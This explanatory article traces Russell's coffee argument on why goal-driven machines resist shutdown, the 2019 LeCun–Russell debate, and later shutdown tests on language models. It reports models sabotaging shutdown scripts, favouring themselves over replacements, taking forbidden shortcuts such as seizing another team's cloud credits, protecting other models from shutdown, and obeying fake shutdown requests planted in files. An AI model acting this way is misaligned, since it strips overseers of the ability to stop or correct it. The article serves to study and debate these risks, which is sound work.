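# Stuart Russell's "can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" argument and the evidence from shutdown tests on language models

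## What does the coffee argument say?

In the coffee argument, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a machine built to pursue almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve anything while off. He summarizes this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Yann LeCun and other researchers disputed the argument's importance in 2019. From 2024 on, researchers reported language models that interfered with their own shutdown in tests.

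Russell criticises a way of building AI that he calls the standard model. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, he describes it as giving a machine a fixed objective and counting the machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve that objective. Other fields use a similar approach. Control engineers design systems to minimise a cost function, and statisticians do much the same with prediction error.

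Russell thinks the weakness is that people can seldom write down everything they care about. This hardly matters between two humans, because both understand the limits on a request for coffee. Russell told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that nobody who asks for a cup means that the other person should kill for it, empty a bank account or trudge 300 miles across a desert. A standard-model machine with the objective "fetch the coffee" has no such limits, because its objective covers only the coffee.

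### Where the line comes from

The idea predates Russell's coffee example. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, presented it at a conference in 2008. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the version of the talk that he posted online, he warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown unless its designers took great care. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) defines a drive as a subgoal that appears in a wide variety of systems because it helps with whatever each system is for, and that the system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts it. Under this definition, a designer could build in something that contradicts the drive.

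The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary that most later writers use. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, such as delivering the coffee. An instrumental goal is one it pursues only as a means to a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the thesis of instrumental convergence, that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental ones. Staying switched on is the obvious candidate. He also claims that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together, the two theses rule out one easy reply to Russell, that a clever enough machine would see that coffee is not worth resisting shutdown for.

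Russell introduced the argument in June 2016 in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, an article in Scientific American. He wrote that a robot whose sole directive was to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch. He called this wish to go on existing "a logical consequence" of having any purpose, rather than something innate or built in by the robot's designers. The article does not quite use the familiar wording, "can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". That appeared a few months later in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a technical paper Russell co-wrote, which credits the article for the line and Omohundro for the underlying point. Russell made the line central to his April 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, and advised the audience to repeat it to themselves three times a day.

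### The argument step by step

Russell's slides for a 2020 lecture, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, give the argument in three lines: I must fetch the coffee, I can't do that if I'm dead, therefore I must disable my off switch. This version leaves out some premises, and most of the later dispute is about them. The full argument is as follows.

1. The machine's final goal is to deliver the coffee, and nothing else counts in its objective.
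2. Someone may switch the machine off before it delivers.
3. If that happens, the coffee does not arrive.
4. The machine can make this less likely, at a cost smaller than the loss it expects to avoid.
5. The machine takes whichever action scores best on its objective.
6. So the machine interferes with the switch.

Russell gave a formal version of the argument in the 2019 exchange, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choice in which actions lead to new states with given probabilities and rewards. The agent gets a reward only for fetching the coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell pointed out that the optimal solution includes pressing the button.

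A milder variant, in which the agent disables its own switch and leaves the human alone, shows what drives the result. Let the coffee be worth 1. Let the chance that the human switches the agent off on the way be p = 0.1, and let disabling the switch cost c = 0.01 in time and effort. The agent then compares two plans:

- Go straight for the coffee: (1 − p) × 1 = 0.9.
- Disable the switch, then fetch the coffee: 1 − c = 0.99.

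The second plan is better whenever c is less than p. Russell's own version mentions no penalty for pressing the button. If c is zero, any chance of shutdown is enough to favor the second plan, which is why he could write "however small". If c is positive, p has to exceed it. For example, if the human reached for the switch only once in 200 trips (p = 0.005), the agent would do better to leave the switch alone for any c above 0.005. For a task worth V instead of 1, the condition becomes c < pV, so a more valuable task justifies a larger c.

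This calculation has no term for survival. If the coffee is worth nothing, the agent loses 0.01 by disabling the switch and gains nothing, so it leaves the switch alone. The same is true if a second robot would deliver the coffee just as well whenever the first was switched off, provided that the objective rewards the coffee's arrival and not the first robot's part in it. An agent with a survival drive, meaning a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task, would disable the switch in both cases. Russell's point depends on his agent having no such drive. In an earlier Vanity Fair interview, he had objected to LeCun's view that machines would lack any self-preservation instinct unless people built one in, replying that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" already has a reason to preserve itself.

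### Russell's remedy: the off-switch game

Russell's answer is to remove the fixed objective. He proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. *The Off-Switch Game* analyzes how this design affects a machine's incentive to resist shutdown.

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot has a plan and moves first. It can carry out the plan at once without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or press the off switch. The robot's payoff is the same as the human's. The human knows what the plan is worth to her, but the robot can only assign probabilities to its possible values.

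Suppose the robot estimates a 0.6 probability that its plan is worth +1 to the human and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −1.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfectly rational human | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability e | 1 − e | −e | 0.6 − e |

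A robot that only averaged over its uncertainty would value the plan at 0.2 and go ahead. Deferring is worth three times as much because a rational human presses the switch when the plan is bad and only then. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a rational human never does worse by deferring, and does strictly better if it gives some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad. The human's decision gives the robot information it lacks, and they compare their theorem to the standard result that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. A random power cut, such as one caused by lightning, gives the robot no information about the plan, so the robot gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to one.

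The last row of the table accounts for human error. If the human errs with probability e in either direction, a good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e, or 0.6 − e. The robot defers only if this exceeds 0.2, the value of acting, so e must be below 0.4. At e = 0.5, the human's decision is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth 0.1, half the value of acting.

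The threshold of 0.4 is the robot's own probability that its plan is bad, and the same rule gives the threshold for any robot that thinks its plan is more likely good than bad. A robot that is 95 per cent sure its plan is good will defer only to a human who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. If it has no doubt, it will not defer to anyone who ever errs, so it again has a reason to resist being switched off, as in the coffee argument.

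Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. Russell used a similar case at TED when the host, Chris Anderson, asked whether it would be enough to hardwire one rule, that the machine must comply whenever a human tries to switch it off. Russell called that "a terrible idea". His proposal therefore does not require unconditional obedience, and its safety depends on the machine being appropriately unsure of itself and correctly informed about the people around it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a different model: when the human is only boundedly rational, some uncertainty is necessary, but not sufficient, for the robot to leave its switch alone.

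Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less valuable to the human. This loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also note a limitation of their model, which is that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might do best to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

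### A theorem and a forecast

Russell's argument contains two claims that call for different kinds of evidence. The first is conditional. If an agent maximises the expected value of a fixed objective, shutdown would interfere with that objective, and the agent can prevent shutdown without losing too much expected value, then it will prevent it. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation". When critics answered with scenarios in which resistance would be risky or unnecessary, he complained that they were changing his assumptions and then denying his conclusion. He was right about the logic, and no experiment can refute the conditional. An AI system that lets people switch it off shows only that at least one of the conditions is false of that system.

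The second claim, which is empirical, is that the AI systems people build are or will be agents of this kind. Russell made this claim too. In the 2019 debate he wrote that the worry applies to any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, and that this covers "pretty much all present-day AI systems". LeCun disagreed, arguing that systems at the time were trained in advance and then ran without regard to the objective. The toy MDP cannot settle this disagreement because it assumes an agent of this kind.

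Russell did not expect real machines to match the model exactly. He said on the podcast Mindscape in 2020 that machines will not behave fully rationally, because finding the best action in a complicated world can take more computation than any machine could ever perform. He thought the interesting question was how much closer to rationality machines would get than humans have. The empirical claim is therefore a matter of degree. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that a "sufficiently capable" machine with a fixed objective will defend itself against interference, but he does not specify how capable it must be.

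Russell does not appear to have said when a machine would first tamper with an off switch. The dates he did give are for the arrival of very powerful AI, and tampering might take far less than superintelligence. In 2016 he wrote that there were "probably decades" in which to plan for superintelligent machines. In *Human Compatible* he declined to predict a timeline and thought success in the next few years "quite unlikely". On Mindscape he expected seriously risky capabilities "more towards the end of the century rather than mid-century", and called this more conservative than the view of most AI researchers.

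The coffee argument is a conditional forecast with no date attached. Compliant machines in 2019 therefore did not count against it, and uncooperative ones in 2025 do not confirm a prediction about timing. Observers can check whether the behaviour follows the pattern of the toy MDP. Shutdown resistance, meaning any behaviour by an AI system that prevents or delays its being switched off, could have many causes, including a survival drive or muddled instructions. If Russell's mechanism is at work, resistance should increase when shutdown threatens a valuable unfinished task, decrease when interfering has greater drawbacks, and disappear when shutdown makes no difference to the task. The strongest evidence against the argument would be a run of capable, goal-directed systems that saw shutdown coming and could easily have prevented it, but did not.

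## What did LeCun and the other critics answer in 2019?

On September 26, 2019, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Animals evolved intelligence because it helped them survive and reproduce, and those goals are built into their nervous systems. LeCun and Zador argued that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, so people can give them whatever goals they choose. They worried more about AI weapons and lost jobs than about a takeover.

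The article does not address whether a goal set by people might give a machine a reason to survive. When LeCun shared it on Facebook, a commenter named Elliot Olds raised this possibility, writing that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its goal. Russell added his toy Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent rewarded only for coffee switches off the human who might switch it off. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked LeCun for a response. LeCun answered with five numbered points and added others as the thread went on. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

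### After the coffee arrives

LeCun's first point was that the robot loses its reason for self-preservation once it has brought the coffee, and that people can turn it off then. Russell did not dispute this, and in his model the agent has no reward left to protect after delivery. But this means the robot does have such a reason before delivery, and if it breaks the switch on the way to the kitchen, the switch is still broken when it comes back. The point also applies only to goals that a machine can finish, and Olds's stock trader could always make more money.

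### Would anyone leave out the safeguards?

LeCun relied mainly on safeguard terms, the parts of an objective that penalise unwanted behaviour. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without them. He compared this to building cars without brakes, which would kill people but which no one would have reason to do. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the thread, likewise asked why people would build a coffee robot capable of killing without also giving it guidelines that put a life above coffee.

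Safeguard terms do work in the toy MDP. Take the earlier example, in which the coffee is worth 1, the chance of shutdown is p = 0.1 and disabling the switch costs c = 0.01. Now add a penalty L = 0.2 for disabling the switch:

- Go straight for the coffee: 1 − p = 0.9.
- Disable the switch, then fetch the coffee: 1 − c − L = 0.79.

The agent leaves the switch alone whenever c + L exceeds p, so any penalty above 0.09 would have been enough. LeCun was right that a simple penalty term can stop the agent from interfering with the switch.

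The designer has to choose L without knowing every task in advance. If a task is worth V, the condition becomes c + L > pV, and with L = 0.2 the agent goes back to disabling the switch once V exceeds 2.1. A larger L solves that problem, but it does not help if the agent can avoid shutdown in a way the penalty does not cover. Suppose the agent can lock the kitchen door so that the human cannot reach the switch, which lowers its payoff by 0.02. The switch still works, so the agent incurs no penalty, and this plan is worth 0.98. The designer can penalise locking doors too, but there may be other workarounds that nobody has thought of.

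Russell doubted that designers could close all such gaps. He told Rossi there was "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and putting them into the machine. Richard Mallah agreed with Russell, adding that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective and that people have financial reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell accepts that a fixed objective may be fine in an artificial setting such as a simulated Go board. In the real world, he sees "very little chance" of specifying objectives completely and correctly, and he compares designers to people who get three wishes from a genie and use the last one to undo the first two.

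Russell's best evidence came from Facebook, LeCun's employer. As an example of how companies correct objectives, LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook stopped because it had chosen the wrong objective. Its engineers had put that objective into a system that reached billions of people, which was the kind of mistake LeCun thought only fools would make. LeCun called the story unremarkable, since institutions routinely change incentives when bad side effects appear. The episode supports Russell's view that competent people make such mistakes and LeCun's view that they can fix them. But Facebook's software could not resist the change, so the episode is little evidence about machines that could.

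*Fetch The Coffee!*, a blog post from the following month, gives a better version of LeCun's argument than he had. A robot with every step of coffee-fetching programmed in, like a Roomba with a cup holder, is too limited to be the machine Russell fears. That machine would have to understand an ordinary request well enough to work out whose coffee to bring and how much, and to know that it should not freeze the coffee to prevent spills or travel by way of Timbuktu. The post argues that it would be odd for a machine to get all this right from general knowledge and then conclude that a delivery that killed someone was a success. A machine that competent might therefore have some safeguards without anyone adding them.

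One commenter objected that such a machine's real objective would be something like satisfying requests. If its designers defined that slightly wrong, the machine could fetch coffee perfectly and still do something terrible, such as breeding creatures whose requests are easy to satisfy. The objection has merit, because understanding what people want does not guarantee pursuing it. But the post argues reasonably that a machine trained to follow ordinary requests could do both, and a toy MDP cannot settle whether it would.

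### Correcting or stopping a machine that goes wrong

LeCun did not expect designers to get everything right the first time. He noted that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. He argued that any competent designer would include a way to add new terms to the objective later. He thought this would be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, while society can influence people only through education and laws. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave without reprogramming it.

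The coffee argument applies to correction as well as to shutdown. A robot that maximises its original objective of fetching coffee has the same reason to stop someone from changing that objective to tea, because the coffee would then not arrive. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique of a design that LeCun proposed later, lists preventing outside changes to one's desires among the usual instrumental goals, alongside staying alive. It also argues that several of the built-in cost terms in LeCun's design work directly against human control. LeCun's plan to correct machines later therefore depends on his safeguard terms making the machine accept correction.

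Bengio said that weak agents with slightly wrong objectives do limited, local damage, but more powerful agents can exploit the error more easily and do more harm, which leaves people less time to react.

LeCun also thought that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack. He pointed out that a virus can kill a person despite being infinitely less intelligent. Russell answered a similar reply, that people can always just switch a machine off, in his October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He wrote that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of that and taken precautions, and that relying on the switch would be like expecting to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, just by putting stones on the right squares. His answer assumes a machine that can outthink its operators, so it is much weaker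 for less capable machines.

LeCun's other defence was a second machine designed only to neutralise the first. He claimed that the second machine would win every time if both had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Zador similarly proposed protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots. Russell called this "frankly terrifying". Bengio took Russell to mean that the protectors would have weapons and could have the wrong values themselves. LeCun replied that they would be more like police, with authority over AI systems only.

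LeCun also suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the discriminator, learns to spot the fakes that another produces. Bengio answered that systems that judge others tend to be biased. He said that if the discriminator stops learning, training the other network against it fails, because that network ends up producing a single kind of output. A machine that judged other machines by a fixed but flawed standard could fail in much the same way as an incomplete list of penalties.

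### Would resistance pay?

Zador disputed that switching off the human is the robot's best plan. He argued that humans or protector robots might retaliate unless the robot was omnipotent, and that an omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that switching off the human was optimal in the MDP he had defined. Zador compared this to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural or likely solution.

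Russell's example has no retaliation. Suppose pressing the button brings a 30 per cent chance that someone stops the robot before it delivers. The plan is then worth 0.7, less than the 0.9 the robot gets by accepting its 10 per cent chance of shutdown. If the button has no other drawback, Zador's objection works whenever retaliation is likelier than shutdown. It is weaker against quieter forms of resistance, which might provoke nobody. The forcefield would itself stop people from switching the robot off, and Russell replied that this, too, is something "we are trying to avoid".

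LeCun claimed that instrumental goals drive behaviour much less strongly than hardwired ones. Otherwise, he asked, why don't non-social animals such as orangutans try to dominate others? In the toy MDP, the strength of an instrumental goal varies. Avoiding shutdown is worth pV, the chance of shutdown times the value of the task, which can be tiny or nearly as large as V. Orangutans are some evidence that an intelligent creature need not seek dominance, although LeCun and Zador mention in their Scientific American article that competing males occasionally fight over females. But a robot can protect its off switch without wanting to dominate anyone, so orangutans are poor evidence about shutdown.

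### Was it too early to worry?

LeCun also thought the discussion was premature. Until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels" (quoted in The Next Web, *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots*, 2019). Russell replied that people can see that improving the standard model would be a problem without knowing how future systems will achieve their objectives.

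LeCun answered that essentially no existing AI system was autonomous, because none could spontaneously depart from the behaviour it had learned in training. Some programs found new strategies for reaching an objective in games and simple simulations, but they learned too inefficiently to be practical in the real world. This was a fair description of most AI in 2019. He was objecting to Russell's urgency more than to his reasoning, and the objection no longer applies once people build systems that plan towards goals in real settings.

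### What divided the two sides

Bengio thought the main dispute was whether people can handle value misalignment, the gap between a machine's objective and what people want. He was not certain they could, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. LeCun gave no probability himself. He thought the two sides might agree that objectives must be updatable, but that they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system whose objective nobody could modify.

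Bengio also worried that a single foolish or greedy person could release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build safe ones. LeCun's comparison with brakes does not address this, because it holds only if every manufacturer fits brakes.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who was trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically at the time, later reviewed the debate and found it badly confused. The participants often argued about different cases. Russell described one environment with one reward, Zador changed the environment by adding retaliation, and LeCun changed the reward by adding safeguards, so all three could be right about their own case. Turner thought they should have fixed the task environment, said what kinds of objective they believed the agent might have, and argued about how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal or that an agent would learn to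 do it.

Turner and colleagues addressed the question in this form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). They proved that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, including many in which the agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. For example, suppose being off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on is optimal three times out of four. The result does not refute LeCun, who expected designers to choose their reward functions with safety in mind. Turner later came to think that optimal policies are a misleading guide to the AI systems people actually train.

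### What each side would expect from a shutdown test

Nobody in the thread predicted the results of a shutdown test. The expectations below are reconstructed from each side's arguments. They apply to a capable system that sees shutdown coming and could easily prevent it.

| Situation | Russell's position | LeCun and Zador's position |
|---|---|---|
| During a task | Resistance if the objective covers only the task, and more of it when the unfinished task is worth more | Little or none in a well-designed system, and developers can correct any that appears |
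| After a task | None, if the goal is finished | None |
| During a task, when told that shutdown comes first | Compliance if the instruction becomes part of what the system pursues, otherwise resistance | Compliance, because a simple safeguard is enough |

Resisting shutdown during a task would fit Russell's account, but one case would not refute LeCun, who expected mistakes. It would be stronger evidence against him if developers tried to remove the behaviour and failed. Both sides expect no resistance once the task is finished, so resistance at that point would suggest a survival drive or some other cause.

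A clear instruction to put shutdown first is a harder test for LeCun than for Russell. If a system understood the instruction and still resisted, that would count against LeCun's claim that adding simple terms to the objective is enough to prevent resistance. If it complied, LeCun would have some support, but Russell could reply that the instruction had changed the objective.

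## What have shutdown tests on language models found?

In December 2024, Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, showed that language models could disable human oversight when a prompt pushed them strongly towards a goal. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) counts this as evidence of what models can do rather than what they tend to do. Palisade Research, a firm that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the tendency in 2025. It gave models very basic maths problems, which they had to request one at a time. The instructions warned that the machine might shut down before the work was finished, and asked the model to allow this.

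Most models complied when Palisade asked them to allow a shutdown. The Gemini, Claude and Grok models always did, but OpenAI's o3 interfered in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* (May 2025). When Palisade left out that request, o3 interfered in 79 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary*.

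Palisade published a larger study of 13 models in September 2025. ScienceAlert reports that 8 of them interfered with shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials when the instructions did not mention it, and 6 did when told to allow it. Grok 4 interfered in 92.6 per cent of runs without the instruction to allow shutdown and 72 per cent with it. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 never interfered unless Palisade told them to avoid shutdown.

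Critics said the instructions were ambiguous, so Palisade tried stricter ones that year, including a line that allowing shutdown should "take priority over literally any other instruction". Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 then showed no meaningful resistance, but o3 still resisted 23 per cent of the time, according to Landymore's *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a “Survival Drive”*. Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* links this rise to the stricter wording, while ScienceAlert links the 97 per cent to moving the instruction into the system prompt, the part of a model's input that should carry more authority than a user's message. The press reports don't settle what caused the rise.

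*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the problem Palisade identified lies largely with Grok 4. That fairly describes the highest rates, but o3's rate of 23 per cent is too high to ignore.

### Google DeepMind's version of the test

In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda reported a similar experiment in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They reconstructed the test from transcripts that Palisade had released and ran it first on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep requesting maths questions until it received the message "Done", then submit all its answers at once. On its third request, it was told that the next one would shut it down, so a model that complied would never submit any answers.

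They counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next action was to make the request that triggered the shutdown. If it first looked through files, saved its results or tried to submit early, the run counted as a failure, even if the model later accepted the shutdown. Palisade counted only successful interference as a failure, so the two groups' failure rates are not comparable.

| Situation | Immediate compliance by Gemini 2.5 Pro (1,000 runs each) |
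|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that shutdown may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same instruction, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the clarified instructions, including the version with a threat of replacement. They also complied in all 500 runs where shutdown came after the task, as both sides of the 2019 debate would have expected.

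Whenever Gemini failed to comply after a warning, its written reasoning included the need for a way to complete its main task, or at least to keep its progress. But some failures were attempts to comply, in which the model did nothing because it took inaction to be the way to accept a shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore clarified the instructions to say that shutdown took priority and to tell the model to keep requesting tasks. The rise in compliance from 84 to 100 per cent reflects both changes.

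A model can get a perfect score even if its true failure rate is above zero. If it fails with probability r on each run, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. A model with a failure rate of one in a thousand would have a better than one-in-three chance of a perfect score over 1,000 runs. For 1,000 runs, the chance falls to 5 per cent when r is about 0.3 per cent, so a perfect score rules out higher rates at 95 per cent confidence. For 500 runs, the limit is about 0.6 per cent. These limits apply only to this prompt in this environment, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their instructions would work elsewhere.

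### The dispute over wording

Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. To find out why their own results differed, Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Palisade's clarified prompts in their environment. Those prompts worked less well than their own, so the wording explains at least part of the difference. Their prompt may have worked better because it told the model what to do next, whereas the strict Palisade prompt that Live Science quotes only told it to allow the shutdown. The choice of models also matters, since Google DeepMind did not report any results for Grok 4.

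Google DeepMind concluded that this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure a preference for survival, though it did not rule out a mild one. Palisade replied that models will often face conflicting instructions in the real world. Both points are reasonable, because an ambiguous prompt is a poor way to find out why a model resists shutdown but may be a good way to find out whether it will resist when an ordinary user writes the instructions. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post suggested measuring how strongly a model weighs the usefulness of staying on, rather than whether some instruction can override that consideration.

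The same problem affects tests with higher stakes. In June 2025, Anthropic placed 16 models, including its own Claude Opus 4, in a fictional company and found that they often resorted to serious misconduct to avoid replacement or pursue their assigned goals (Salib, *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, 2025). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation from these tests and one other study as weakly positive. It notes that Anthropic's scenarios made a harmful act the only way to preserve the model's goal, so the models may have been solving the problem the scenario set.

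According to Kahn (2026) in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, a Google DeepMind team reported in March 2026 that such behaviour almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. Weeks later, researchers at Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, tried to prevent the shutdown of other AI models without being prompted to.

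### Same facts, different role

A model that interferes with its shutdown during a task might be protecting itself or just trying to finish. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues tried to isolate self-preservation by leaving out the task. They gave a model the benchmark scores of two AI systems, one in use and one proposed as its replacement, and asked whether to switch. The replacement scored higher on average, by up to 5 percentage points. They asked each question twice, telling the model once that it was the system in use and once that it was the replacement.

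A consistent adviser gives the same answer in both roles, whether it recommends the upgrade or decides that a small improvement does not justify the cost of switching. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the old system when it plays that system, but recommends the new one when it plays the replacement.

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had a rate above 40 per cent. Rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for the version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning. The rate rose from 20.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2, so models did not improve steadily between versions.

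A model could give inconsistent answers because it favors itself in the role of the old system or in the role of the replacement. To check which, Migliarini and colleagues also asked each model to judge as a neutral outsider. Answers in the replacement role usually agreed with the neutral judgment. In the models with the highest rates of inconsistency, answers in the old system's role usually did not, which suggests resistance to replacement. However, the pattern varied with the size of the improvement. When the improvement was small, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, mostly sided with the old system in the neutral role.

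The test measures advice, and the model has no shutdown mechanism to interfere with. It may also be arguing for its side only because it was assigned that role. A low rate is ambiguous too, because it may reflect deference to challengers. In a version with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have deferred in this way, since it accepted replacement by other models 51 to 100 per cent of the time, even by some with lower scores.

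The prompt's wording also made a large difference here. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's rate fell from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent when the prompt told it to accept replacement, and the reasoning version's rate fell from 33.2 to 3.2 per cent.

### Resistance during ordinary work

Two other 2026 studies tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In *Instrumental Choices*, published in May, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven workplace tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy forbade in most conditions. In one task, the agent had to submit its analyses before the machine it was using went out of service, and the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown controls. Most of the other tasks did not involve the agent's own shutdown. In one of these, the shortcut was to take another team's cloud credits without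 approval.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each. Three tasks, including the shutdown task, accounted for 73 of the 86 cases.

Each task came in eight versions, with 210 runs of each version across all models and tasks. This let the researchers change one condition at a time:

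- With the official procedure available, models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 runs. When it was blocked, they did so in 37.
- Describing the task as critical made no difference, and adding talk of the agent's own existence did not increase the rate either.
- When policy permitted the shortcut and it helped with the task, models took it in 17 runs. When policy permitted it but it was useless, they took it in 1.

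The last comparison holds permission constant, so it is good evidence that usefulness matters. The blocked procedure had a larger effect, but not all models responded to it in the same way. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 took the credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18.

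In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues tested shutdown alone, on a much larger scale. They took recordings of agents working on programming tasks, inserted a shutdown request and observed how a model responded. They used 50 tasks from each of three collections: the standard benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and SWE-chat, which contains real developers' sessions with AI. With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten positions for it in each task, this came to 63,000 tests.

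An agent that receives the message "stop now" may be unable to tell whether it comes from its operator or an attacker, a problem that earlier tests had largely left open. To address this, Biyani and colleagues let the model check a digital signature on the request. They also ran a smaller test on the two benchmarks without this check. The table gives the percentage of responses that did not comply.

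| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without | SWE-chat, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
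| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0 | 23.0 | 0 |

Four of the seven models almost always stopped when the check was available. Without it, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests on Terminal-Bench, which might be sensible caution. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents had to read, Fable 5 obeyed only 1 of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. A low rate of resistance can therefore mean that a model is easy for an attacker to stop.

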